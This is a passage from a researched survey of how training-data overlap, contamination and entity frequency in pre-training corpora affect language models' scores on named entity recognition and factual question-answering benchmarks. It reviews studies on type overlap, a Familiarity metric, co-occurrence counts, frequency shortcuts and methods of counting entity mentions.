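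It is hard to guarantee that a model has seen no labelled examples once it has been trained on much of the web, because the web contains copies of labelled datasets. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, a 2023 post from HiTZ, a Basque research centre for language technology, describes a simple check. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the first training examples of CoNLL-2003, and it produced them with their labels.

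CoNLL-2003 is still used as a zero-shot test. *DE-NER* (2026), which proposes a way of prompting models through dialogue, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scores an F1 of 70.6 on it with a plain prompt. Systems trained on CoNLL's labelled sentences reach about 93. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 91 on people but only 21 on the miscellaneous category, which follows CoNLL's own rules and includes nationalities, events, titles of works and other things. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the same family as the ChatGPT of 2023, so a model can probably do poorly on a labelled collection when prompted, even if it has read part of it.

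### Entity types shared between tuning data and tests

Tuning on labelled data from other sources also introduces overlap in entity types, which are categories such as "person" or "river". The training data may contain a type but not a particular entity's name, or the reverse. Type overlap is the share of a benchmark's types whose names also occur as types in the tuning data. The calculation is the same as for entity coverage, with types in place of entities.

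Golde and colleagues measured the overlap in entity types between five large tuning datasets and seven benchmarks popular in zero-shot work. GPT-3.5 labelled the text of two of the tuning datasets, NuNER and PileNER. LitSet and NERetrieve take their labels from knowledge bases, and AskNews consists of labelled news articles. The benchmarks cover film and restaurant queries and articles on AI, literature, music, politics and science. Type overlap exceeded 80% for every tuning dataset except NERetrieve, and in some cases reached 100%. A language model that labels text freely presumably often chooses the same common words for entity types as the people who design tests.

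The researchers then trained GLiNER, a model that takes a list of types together with a text, on each dataset. It generally scored higher on types that were in the tuning data than on types that were not. Among the shared types, F1 rose with the logarithm of the number of training mentions:

F1 ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of mentions of the type)

The slope b ranged from 0.04 for NERetrieve and AskNews to 0.08 for LitSet, so a tenfold increase in mentions was associated with a gain of four to eight points.

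Models generally did better on entity types that appeared in their training data, but LitSet was an exception. Models trained on it did worse on types with fewer than about 100 mentions than on types missing from it. Golde and colleagues attribute this to sparse labelling, since LitSet's labels come from a source that was meant for entity linking and leaves many names unmarked. A model trained on such text learns to skip names it should mark.

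These comparisons do not prove that exposure to a type caused the higher scores. NuNER has about 192,000 types, so a benchmark type missing from it is likely to be unusual and may be hard for that reason. The unseen average is also based on few types. The seven benchmarks have 85 types in all, counting repeats, so an overlap of 80% leaves at most 17 unseen.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, made the same comparison for a model tuned to follow the written guidelines that human labellers use. They counted a type as seen even if the training data had only a near equivalent, such as "geopolitical entity" for "country". Without guidelines, the model's average F1 was 41.2 on seen types and 31.6 on unseen ones. With guidelines, it scored 54.6 and 47.5, and the largest version, with 34 billion parameters, scored 54.7 and 51.4.

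An entity type seen in training can also cause errors when a benchmark defines it differently. In the literature benchmark, "person" excludes writers, and the smallest GoLLIE model scored 54.6 on seen types but 67.4 on unseen ones. In the politics benchmark, it often labelled political parties as organisations, as its training data did. The older taggers had similar trouble with names that appeared in training only under another label.

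Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* that every type name in their 15 recognition benchmarks occurs in the training data of their model, CALON. They therefore describe the benchmarks as tests of transfer to new domains and labelling rules. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between a type's number of training mentions and its F1. Average F1 was 58.8 for the third of types with the fewest mentions, 54.8 for the middle third and 61.3 for the third with the most.

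This result conflicts less with the log-linear relation than it seems. CALON's "rare" types have up to 13,400 mentions and its frequent ones more than 77,924, at least 5.8 times as many. At a slope of 0.04, the relation predicts a difference of about three points or more, and the observed difference between the top and bottom thirds is 2.5. The result provides little evidence about types with only a few dozen mentions.

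Wang and colleagues also report a much stronger kind of overlap in InstructUIE, an earlier model whose released version had been trained on the training set of the restaurant-query benchmark. InstructUIE scored 80.9 on that benchmark, and CALON scored 66.5.

### The Familiarity metric

Type overlap treats "human" and "person" as unrelated because the strings differ, and like entity coverage it ignores frequency. Golde and colleagues designed Familiarity to take account of both similarity and frequency. For each type t in the benchmark, the calculation goes as follows:

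1. A separate language model turns t and every training type into vectors. The similarity of two types is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to zero, so it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Each training type's similarity to t goes into a list once for every mention of that type in the training data.
3. The list is sorted from highest to lowest and cut to the first K values, s₁ to s_K. Golde and colleagues set K to 1,000.
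4. Familiarity is a weighted average of these values, in which the value at position k has weight 1/k:

Familiarity(t) = (s₁ + s₂/2 + … + s_K/K) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

A benchmark's Familiarity is the average over its entity types. Suppose the test type is "person", and the training data mentions "human" (similarity 0.8) twice and "location" (similarity 0.3) 500 times. If K is 3, the list is 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, and Familiarity is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 1.83, or about 0.71. If the training data mentioned "human" only once, Familiarity would be about 0.57.

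The table gives the results for the five datasets, with F1 averaged over the seven benchmarks. The AskNews model had already been trained on NuNER.

| Tuning data | Sentences | Entity types | Familiarity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 3,438,000 | 500 | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 973,000 | 242,900 | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 972,000 | 192,100 | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 45,900 | 12,600 | 0.887 | 56.8 |
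| AskNews | 49,400 | 12,600 | 0.899 | 58.5 |

LitSet shows why a simple overlap figure is not enough. It contains nearly all the benchmark types, but its types average only about three mentions each, compared with about 75 in PileNER, so its Familiarity is lower. Its F1 is also lower. Within each dataset, a type's Familiarity correlated moderately with its F1 (0.30 to 0.52).

The datasets also differ in label quality, so varying Familiarity within one dataset is a better test. Golde and colleagues did this by keeping only training types that were close to, moderately close to or far from the benchmark types. With one way of choosing NuNER types, Familiarity fell from 0.81 to 0.63 to 0.53 across the three subsets, and F1 fell from 45.8 to 33.6 to 28.0. The pattern was less regular for PileNER, where F1 rose from 26.2 to 29.8 as Familiarity fell from 0.55 to 0.39 with another way of choosing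 types. The types closest to the benchmarks are probably also among the most common, so part of the effect may come from the number of examples.

A type whose exact name has 1,000 training mentions gets the maximum Familiarity of 1, and so does a type with a million. The log-linear relation has no maximum, and the slopes above predict that F1 would be 12 to 24 points higher for the second type. Golde and colleagues also point out that the metric ignores pre-training, from which a model may already know that Google is a technology company. A low Familiarity therefore means that the types were new in tuning, but the model may still know the names well.

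### Replacing the labels with letters

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether language models recognise names or just remember which label belongs to which name. They used eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. Each model had to repeat the input sentence with a label around every name.

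Zhan and colleagues first tested the models without fine-tuning, using five solved examples in the prompt. The scores were far below those of the same models after fine-tuning on CoNLL's 14,041 training sentences, so the researchers concluded that the ability to recognise entities comes mainly from fine-tuning. But a low score with prompting is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model may have learned a name well without learning CoNLL's rules for labelling it, as GPT-3.5's result on the miscellaneous category suggests.

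The second experiment replaced the entity labels with letters: A for organisations, B for people, C for places and D for miscellaneous entities. The text stayed the same. In the sentence "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", the correct answer marks Havel and Albright as B and Czech as D.

The instructions explain what each letter stands for in CoNLL2003-SE but not in CoNLL2003-SO, where the model has to learn the meanings from the training examples. The researchers made the same two versions of CleanCoNLL, a corrected edition of CoNLL2003. Users have to rebuild CleanCoNLL themselves from the original files, so the finished version is unlikely to have been in any pre-training corpus.

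With ordinary labels, the fine-tuned models scored between 93.1 and 93.8 on CoNLL-2003, with an average of 93.36. The letters made almost no difference to the average F1:

| Collection | Letters with explanations (SE) | Letters only (SO) |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| CleanCoNLL | −0.04 | +0.02 |

The average on CoNLL2003-SE was therefore about 93.2. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

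The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tests whether a model depends on the wording of the labels, not whether it is familiar with the names. A model that learned in pre-training that Albright is a person could ignore the rest of the sentence and still keep its score, since fine-tuning would teach it to label people B instead of PER. A model that relied entirely on context would also keep its score. The score would fall only for a model that had memorized the name with the exact label "PER" and could not learn a new label from thousands of examples.

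It also does not remove the overlap with the task training set. Taillé and colleagues found that about half of CoNLL's test mentions are exact repeats of training names. In the lettered versions, these names repeat with the same letter, so a model could memorise the new name-letter pairs during fine-tuning. CleanCoNLL has the same sentences and names, so it does not solve either problem.

Zhan and colleagues explain some individual results by the model's knowledge of names. In "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", an older system based on BERT failed to identify the player, while LLaMA identified him, which they attribute to LLaMA's wider knowledge of the world. LLaMA also labelled "Permian" as a place in a sentence about "Permian cash prices", although CoNLL's rules require the miscellaneous label. They suggest that LLaMA had learned to associate the word with a region during pre-training.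 Two examples cannot establish how often this happens, and a model might recognise "Marcello Cuttitta" as a person from the form of the name alone. Researchers would have to change the names to separate knowledge of a name from use of its context.

### Unseen names in a Sanskrit epic

*Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark mentioned earlier, draws its text from the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient Indian epic. It compares fine-tuned models with prompted ones on names that appear in its training data and on names that don't. The test set favours verses with rare names, so the training data covers only 27% of the test set's distinct surface forms and 50% of its mentions.

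The table gives recall with five broad labels, such as person and location. The prompted models received five solved examples with each verse, so they were not strictly zero-shot.

| Model | Seen in the training data | Unseen in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B, prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3 | 67.2 |

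The fine-tuned models lose about 50 points or more on unseen names, while Gemini loses 19. *Padārtha* attributes the large gaps to heavy reliance on memorisation. The results for Gemma partly support this, since the fine-tuned version finds 18 points more of the seen names than the prompted version but hardly any more of the unseen ones. But the prompted version, which was not trained on the labelled verses, also has a gap of 33 points. Some of that gap may come from the solved examples, which were chosen for their similarity to the test verse and may contain the same names. The rest suggests that the unseen names are harder even without this training, perhaps because they are also rare in other texts.

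A name counts as "unseen" here if its exact string is missing from the benchmark's training data, but Gemini was not fine-tuned on that data. The *Mahābhārata* and a 1904 index of its names are both freely available online. The benchmark's labels derive from this index, which includes descriptions such as "King of the gods" for Indra. Gemini's pre-training data may therefore include many of the "unseen" names, along with explanations of who they are.

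*Padārtha* acknowledges that Gemini's pre-training data may have included the epic, but notes that the benchmark's categories differ from those in existing labelled data. Gemini is therefore unlikely to have memorised the detailed labels. As in the experiment with letters, it could still have learned the names in pre-training and fitted them to the new categories.

As with the drug names in medical text, an unseen string may refer to an entity already seen in another form. The epic often calls its characters by epithets, so Bhīma also appears as Vṛkodara, "he of the voracious appetite". Sanskrit names also change form with grammar.

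Gemini's lead could have causes other than exposure. It may be better at using context. It also marks names more freely than the fine-tuned models, which tends to raise recall. Its overall precision is 66%, compared with 79% for both fine-tuned models in the table, but its overall F1 of 71.1 is still well above the fine-tuned Qwen's 63.8.

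## Factual questions: counting pre-training documents that mention the entities

A factual question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" asks for an entity, Florence, that the question does not name, whereas a system that labels names is given text that already contains them. In a closed-book test, the model cannot consult documents and has to answer from what it learned in training. A corpus that mentions both Dante and Florence can therefore be of little help if it never connects them.

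### Repeated questions and answers

Early work on question answering, like work on name recognition, looked for overlap between the test data and the task's training set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three popular datasets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of queries people typed into search engines, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. The designers of all three split their questions at random into training and test sets.

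Lewis and colleagues measured two kinds of overlap. Answer overlap is the share of test questions with an accepted answer that also answers some training question. Question overlap is the share that reword a training question and have the same answer. A program can find repeated answers, but identifying rewordings takes human judgement, so three experts looked for them in a sample of 1,000 test questions from each collection.

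| Kind of overlap | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it lists nearly 14 accepted forms of each answer on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. Most of the repeated questions are close copies. For example, the Natural Questions test set includes "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set includes "who played pink in the movie the wall".

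The researchers then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions with repeated answers, and on questions with new answers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. T5 and BART are closed-book language models fine-tuned on the training questions. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 documents from Wikipedia before answering. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

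| System | All | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions make up about a third of the test but account for roughly 70% of T5's correct answers. BART does no better overall than the system that copies answers.

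Rarity may also explain part of the drop on new answers. Lewis and colleagues point out that countries, numbers and public figures are common answers, so a test question with one of these answers will usually share it with a training question. The questions with new answers are then mostly about rarer things, which the pre-training corpus probably mentions less often too. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which retrieves text, does much worse on these questions. When T5 answers one correctly, it most likely learned the answer in pre-training, since no training question has it. To measure how much pre-training contributes, researchers have to search the pre-training corpus itself.

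### Documents that mention both entities

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They did not fine-tune the models on either collection. Each prompt contained only four solved examples and the test question, so nearly all of the model's knowledge had to come from pre-training. They counted the documents relevant to each question as follows:

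1. DBpedia Spotlight, an entity-linking program, matched names in five corpora to entries in a database derived from Wikipedia. The corpora were The Pile, C4, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of ROOTS. Linking all 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. For each entity, the researchers stored a list of the documents that mention it.
3. They ran the same program on each question together with its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers became the answer entity. The question entity was whichever entity in the question shared the most documents with it.
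4. The number of relevant documents is the number that appear in both entities' lists.

If documents 3, 7, 12 and 40 mention Dante and documents 7, 12 and 95 mention Florence, the count is two.

Kandpal and colleagues checked how rough this co-occurrence count is by reading one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count can still show a trend across several powers of ten if the share of useful documents is similar for rare and common facts.

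The researchers discarded any question with a count of zero because they assumed the linker had made an error. Entity coverage is therefore 100% by construction. The study shows how accuracy depends on the number of documents, but not how models do on facts that the corpus lacks.

The main results come from two families of open models. The GPT-Neo models have 125 million to 20 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, while the BLOOM models have 560 million to 176 billion and were trained on ROOTS. In both families, accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, a gain of about ten points for each tenfold increase. It was also more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with over 100,000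 relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only one of a question's two entities. Accuracy rose with these counts too, but the relationship disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A single-entity count thus seems to predict accuracy mainly because well-known entities appear alongside many others. Entity coverage uses only single-entity counts, so this is a serious limitation on its use as a guide to factual questions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because models answer few questions with so few shared documents correctly, which leaves little variation in accuracy to predict.

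### Whether the documents cause the difference

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They used the Natural Questions items that five people had answered, and compared each person's answers with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern when given the Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

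Both controls gave everyone the passage to read, so they show that rare questions are not harder to understand, but they leave open whether the answers are equally easy to guess. Someone who has never heard of a particular Italian poet may still guess Florence, but is unlikely to guess a small village.

A retraining experiment tested more directly whether relevant documents affect accuracy. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), removed all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Removal made little difference for questions that originally had few, because both models did badly on them.

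The removed documents made up about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but this does not separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of training on less text. A third model trained without a random 30% of C4 would have shown how much the second effect lowers accuracy on the same questions. Since the general decline was slight, though, the missing documents probably caused most of the drop in accuracy on these questions.

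The experiment also cannot separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of contamination. A web page that prints a TriviaQA question with its answer mentions both entities, so it counts as a relevant document just as a biography does, and removing the relevant documents removes both pages.

### The 2023 forecast for rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of model size. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). Extending the line, they found that to match people or a strong question-answering system, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives a lower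 figure, 10¹⁵, as an example.

The target was demanding because both the people and the question-answering system had documents to read. Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would help much, since moderate increases bring small gains and different corpora document the same facts. Rank correlations between the TriviaQA counts in their five corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The researchers considered retrieval more promising. When they added three Wikipedia passages found by a standard search method to the prompt, the GPT-Neo models improved at every document count, and most on rare facts.

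The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern behind it has held. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy still rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

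In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons a model may answer wrongly: it may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply an entity when given the article's text before it. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, including two that gave the later entity and asked for the earlier one.

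GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could first write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. It could immediately recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning first reduced that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

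Kandpal and colleagues interpret low accuracy on rare facts as a failure to learn them, but these results suggest that recent models have often learned such facts and fail to recall them. However, page views are not document counts, and even the subject of a little-read Wikipedia page is notable enough to have one. Li's hardest questions are more obscure. Some ask for the field and a piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer these reliably. Such facts may well be missing from the models. Accuracy alone cannot show whether they are, because a model can answer wrongly either because it lacks a fact or because it fails to recall it.

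The straight line may also have been the wrong shape to extend. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. Their formula combines model size P with S, the number of works on the topic in a database of research:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. In the steep middle of the curve, which is roughly straight, a tenfold increase in size raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in the number of works raised it by about 0.08.

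If accuracy on rare questions follows an S-shaped curve, which starts out nearly flat, a line fitted to models near the bottom of the curve will greatly overestimate the model size needed for high accuracy. But Li points out that the average of several such curves, one for each level of rarity, is close to a straight line over a wide range. The BLOOM results do not show whether the S-shaped curve or the straight line is the right description.

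### Adding specificity to the count

A co-occurrence count ignores how often each entity appears without the other. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, argue that this matters because a model more easily learns a fact about an entity that appears in few other contexts. Write P(s) for the share of documents that mention the subject of a fact, P(o) for the share that mention the object, and P(s, o) for the share that mention both. Their measure begins with:

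I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂ [P(s, o) ÷ (P(s) × P(o))]

The fraction compares how often the two entities occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that 10% of documents mention both. If no other document mentions either, I is 0.1 × log₂ 10, or about 0.33. If 20% mention the subject and 40% the object, I falls to 0.1 × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.03, though the co-occurrence count is the same. (The paper prints 0.23 and 0.02 for these cases, which are the values with natural logarithms.)

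The researchers then take the logarithm of I and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score they call MI. Finally they bring in the number of parameters, Φ, to get size-dependent mutual information, or SMI:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

The test of the measure used 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces and headquarters, and 24 models with known pre-training data, 21 of them public. For each fact, each model completed 20 differently worded sentences, 20 times each. For the models with more than a billion parameters, R² was between 0.57 and 0.78 for the co-occurrence count and between 0.72 and 0.87 for SMI.

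Those figures describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores, which are much easier to predict than single facts. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the mean squared error on single facts was 0.087 with the count and 0.075 with SMI, or typical errors of about 30 and 27 percentage points. SMI is therefore useful for estimating a model's accuracy on a large set of facts, but not for predicting whether it will get a particular one right.

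Model size contributes almost nothing to this success. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.490 for one with 12 billion. Adding size raised R² by only 0.002 to 0.005. A larger gain was unlikely because Jiang and colleagues fitted each model separately, so size was constant within each fit. Nearly all the improvement over the count comes from specificity.

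Specificity seems to matter most for rare facts. Among the fifth of facts with the lowest co-occurrence, the count's R² for Pythia-12B was 0.05, while SMI's was 0.76. Restricting the range of counts makes the count a worse predictor, which somewhat biases the comparison against it, but the difference is very large. One example is Csepel SC, a sports club in Budapest. It appears in only 398 passages of the corpus, 172 of which also mention Budapest, and the model gave the right city 66% of the time.

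The researchers' example of a common fact that models get wrong is less convincing. Paris and Europe occur together in 3.8 million passages, yet the model completed "Paris is located in" with Europe only 4% of the time. The most likely continuation is France, which is also correct. The low score comes from the list of accepted answers and doesn't measure what the model knows.

### Models that learned from the same text

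Two models trained on the same corpus have the same coverage and counts, so any difference in their scores must come from something else. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on English Wikipedia, using a smaller and a larger version of each of four designs. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the usual design for language models, and xLSTM and Mamba2 are alternatives. They counted the sentences that mention both entities of a fact, then had each model choose among possible answers.

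| Model | Parameters | Fewer than 1,024 sentences | 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

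On the rarer facts, the larger version of each design did better than the smaller one, and Llama did best at both sizes. On the frequent facts there was no such order, and the smaller Llama model beat every larger model. Judging from the overall scores, only about 3% of the facts were frequent, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a test of well-documented facts could easily rank two models wrongly or miss a difference between them.

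Christoph and colleagues summarise each model's efficiency with a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

A higher α means the model gains more from each sentence. It ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 to 0.120 for the larger Llama. At x = 0, the curve predicts a 12% chance for every model, which allows for guesses and for facts stated in ways the count misses. After 10 sentences, it predicts 28% for this GPT-2 and 34% for this Llama. The curve fits frequent facts badly. At 10,000 sentences it predicts 59% and 71%, well below the 83% and 85% that the two models scored on facts with 1,024 or more sentences. Rare facts dominate the fit because there are so many of them, so α is best read as a summary of how well a model learns rare facts.

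### A shortcut in comparing entities

In all these studies, frequent mentions help a model because it learns facts from them. Frequency can also affect an answer directly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The pre-training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of fully open models, mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times. Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often will answer incorrectly.

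The researchers tested models at many points during pre-training. At each point, they tried to predict the model's choices from which entity had appeared more often in the corpus so far, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They judged each clue's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

The first experiments used small models of 163 million parameters, trained on ordinary text with a few correct comparisons mixed in. When the comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, the models first chose the more frequent entity, then favoured a position in the question, and finally chose the correct answer. With 0.01% or none, they never reached the last phase. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for the more frequent entity became much weaker. This is evidence that uneven frequencies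 cause this preference, although selecting text this way also changes which subjects it covers.

The larger OLMo-2 models, which were trained only on natural text, went through the phases in the same order, though some skipped one. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, each asked in both directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the first available checkpoint, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine cases that asked for the smaller or earlier entity, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

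The shortcut can therefore make a score too high or too low. The logarithms of countries' mention counts and areas have a correlation of 0.62. If both logarithms followed a normal distribution, the more frequently mentioned country would be the larger in about 71% of pairs. A model that knew no country's area but always picked the more frequently mentioned one would score 71% when asked for the larger country and 29% when asked for the smaller. Its average across the two questions would be 50%, the same as guessing.

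A model can also change how it answers while its score barely changes. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model got 65.1% of the comparisons right at its first checkpoint, where the frequency shortcut was visible, and 64.7% at its last. By then it mostly favoured one position in the question, and according to Chan and colleagues it never learned the task.

Finished models still show some preference for famous entities. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare entities, such as two rivers by length, and separately asked for the figures being compared. Comparing those figures would have given more correct answers than the models gave. The researchers then balanced the test so that the more popular entity was the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the order of the names and whether or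 not the model's own figures were right. Models were still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right answer was the more popular entity. The order of the names usually had a stronger effect. Larger models relied more on their own figures, as did models of every size when they wrote out their reasoning first.

### Whether such a score is inflated

Factual questions are meant to test recall, so one can argue that a score on them is not inflated merely because it depends on coverage. A model that learned Dante's birthplace from thousands of documents knows it as well as a person who learned it at school. On this view, the results of Kandpal and colleagues describe how models learn facts and do not reveal a flaw in the test.

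The argument is convincing for questions about well-documented entities, but it does not make the score a good forecast for other questions.

 

TriviaQA asks mostly about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Suppose 80% of a test's questions are about well-documented facts and 20% are about rare ones, and the largest BLOOM model answers the first group with 55% accuracy and the second with 25%. The model will score 49% on the test, but a local historian whose questions have the opposite mix can expect 31%. The test is a fair measure of the model's knowledge for someone who asks about similar subjects. It is unclear whether most people do. Search queries such as those in Natural Questions tend to be about well-known subjects, but people may turn to a model because a subject is hard to look up.

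When the count is high, a model can also answer correctly without the knowledge the question is meant to test. A model that has often read "Dante" near "Florence" might name Florence in reply to any question about Dante and a city. Asking where he died would expose this, since the answer is Ravenna. The reverse questions of Calderon and colleagues are a similar check. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it could immediately answer 83% of the direct questions but only 74% of the reverse ones, so a test with only direct questions would overstate how flexible its knowledge is.

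The argument that scores are inflated is strongest when the test is meant to measure reasoning. When asked which of two countries is larger, a model that picks the more famous one has not compared their areas, even if its answer is right. Its score might still predict its accuracy for users who ask which country is larger in similar pairs, because fame and size are correlated there too. The score would not predict its accuracy for users who ask which country is smaller, or who ask about a small but famous country such as Monaco.

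## How entity counts depend on the counting method

Kandpal and colleagues needed a program to identify which words in the corpus referred to Dante and which to Florence before they could count the documents that mention both. A different program would have produced different counts from the same documents, because most well-known entities have several names and many names belong to more than one entity.

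### One passage counted in several ways

*LMEnt*, a suite for tracing a model's knowledge to its training data, consists of an annotated copy of English Wikipedia and 12 small models trained on it. The paper illustrates the counting problem with the article on Josh Allen, an American football player. A shortened version might read: "Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills. In his Buffalo years, he has taken the team to the playoffs six times. He also raises money for a children's hospital in Buffalo."

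The passage mentions the football team three times, as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and the city of Buffalo once. The table shows what each method would count, based on the annotations in the developers' example.

| Method | Team | City |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 3 | 1 |
| Search for "Buffalo Bills" and "Buffalo, New York" | 1 | 0 |
| Search for "Buffalo" | 3 | 3 |
| Hyperlinks | 1 | 0 |
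| Entity linking | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference | 3 | 1 |

Searching for "Buffalo" gives the right total for the team only by luck, because it misses "the team" but counts a mention of the city where the hospital is. Hyperlinks are reliable because human editors add them, but Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so counting links can miss later mentions. An entity linker compares the words around a name with a short description of each candidate. Here it identifies the city but does not connect the second "Buffalo" with the team.

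Coreference resolution groups the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills" and "the team", but does not identify that thing. The developers therefore take the identity from any expression in the group that has a hyperlink or an entity link. They do this for the whole article before cutting it into chunks, the pieces of text that the model processes separately. Otherwise, they could not tell which Allen was meant in a later chunk that used only his surname.

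Together, the three methods found about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities in 3.6 billion tokens. Hyperlinks identified 115 million mentions, entity linking 203 million and coreference 310 million, with many mentions found by more than one method. Only about 4.3 million of the entities have any hyperlinks, so a count based on hyperlinks alone would wrongly treat about 40% of the entities as unseen.

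### Errors that raise coverage and errors that lower it

Missed mentions lower coverage and false matches raise it, mainly for rare entities, because an entity counts as covered if the method finds it once. If a method misses each mention independently with a probability of 30%, it will miss an entity with two mentions 9% of the time but will almost never miss one with ten. In practice, the misses are not independent. For example, a search for "The New York Times" will miss every mention written as "NYT".

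A false match changes coverage only if the method has found no real mention of the entity, but in that case a single false match is enough to count the entity as covered. A large corpus is likely to contain one. If the chance of a false match is one in a million per document, a corpus of ten million documents will almost certainly have at least one. A higher threshold, such as ten mentions, gives some protection, but it also excludes entities that have only a few real mentions.

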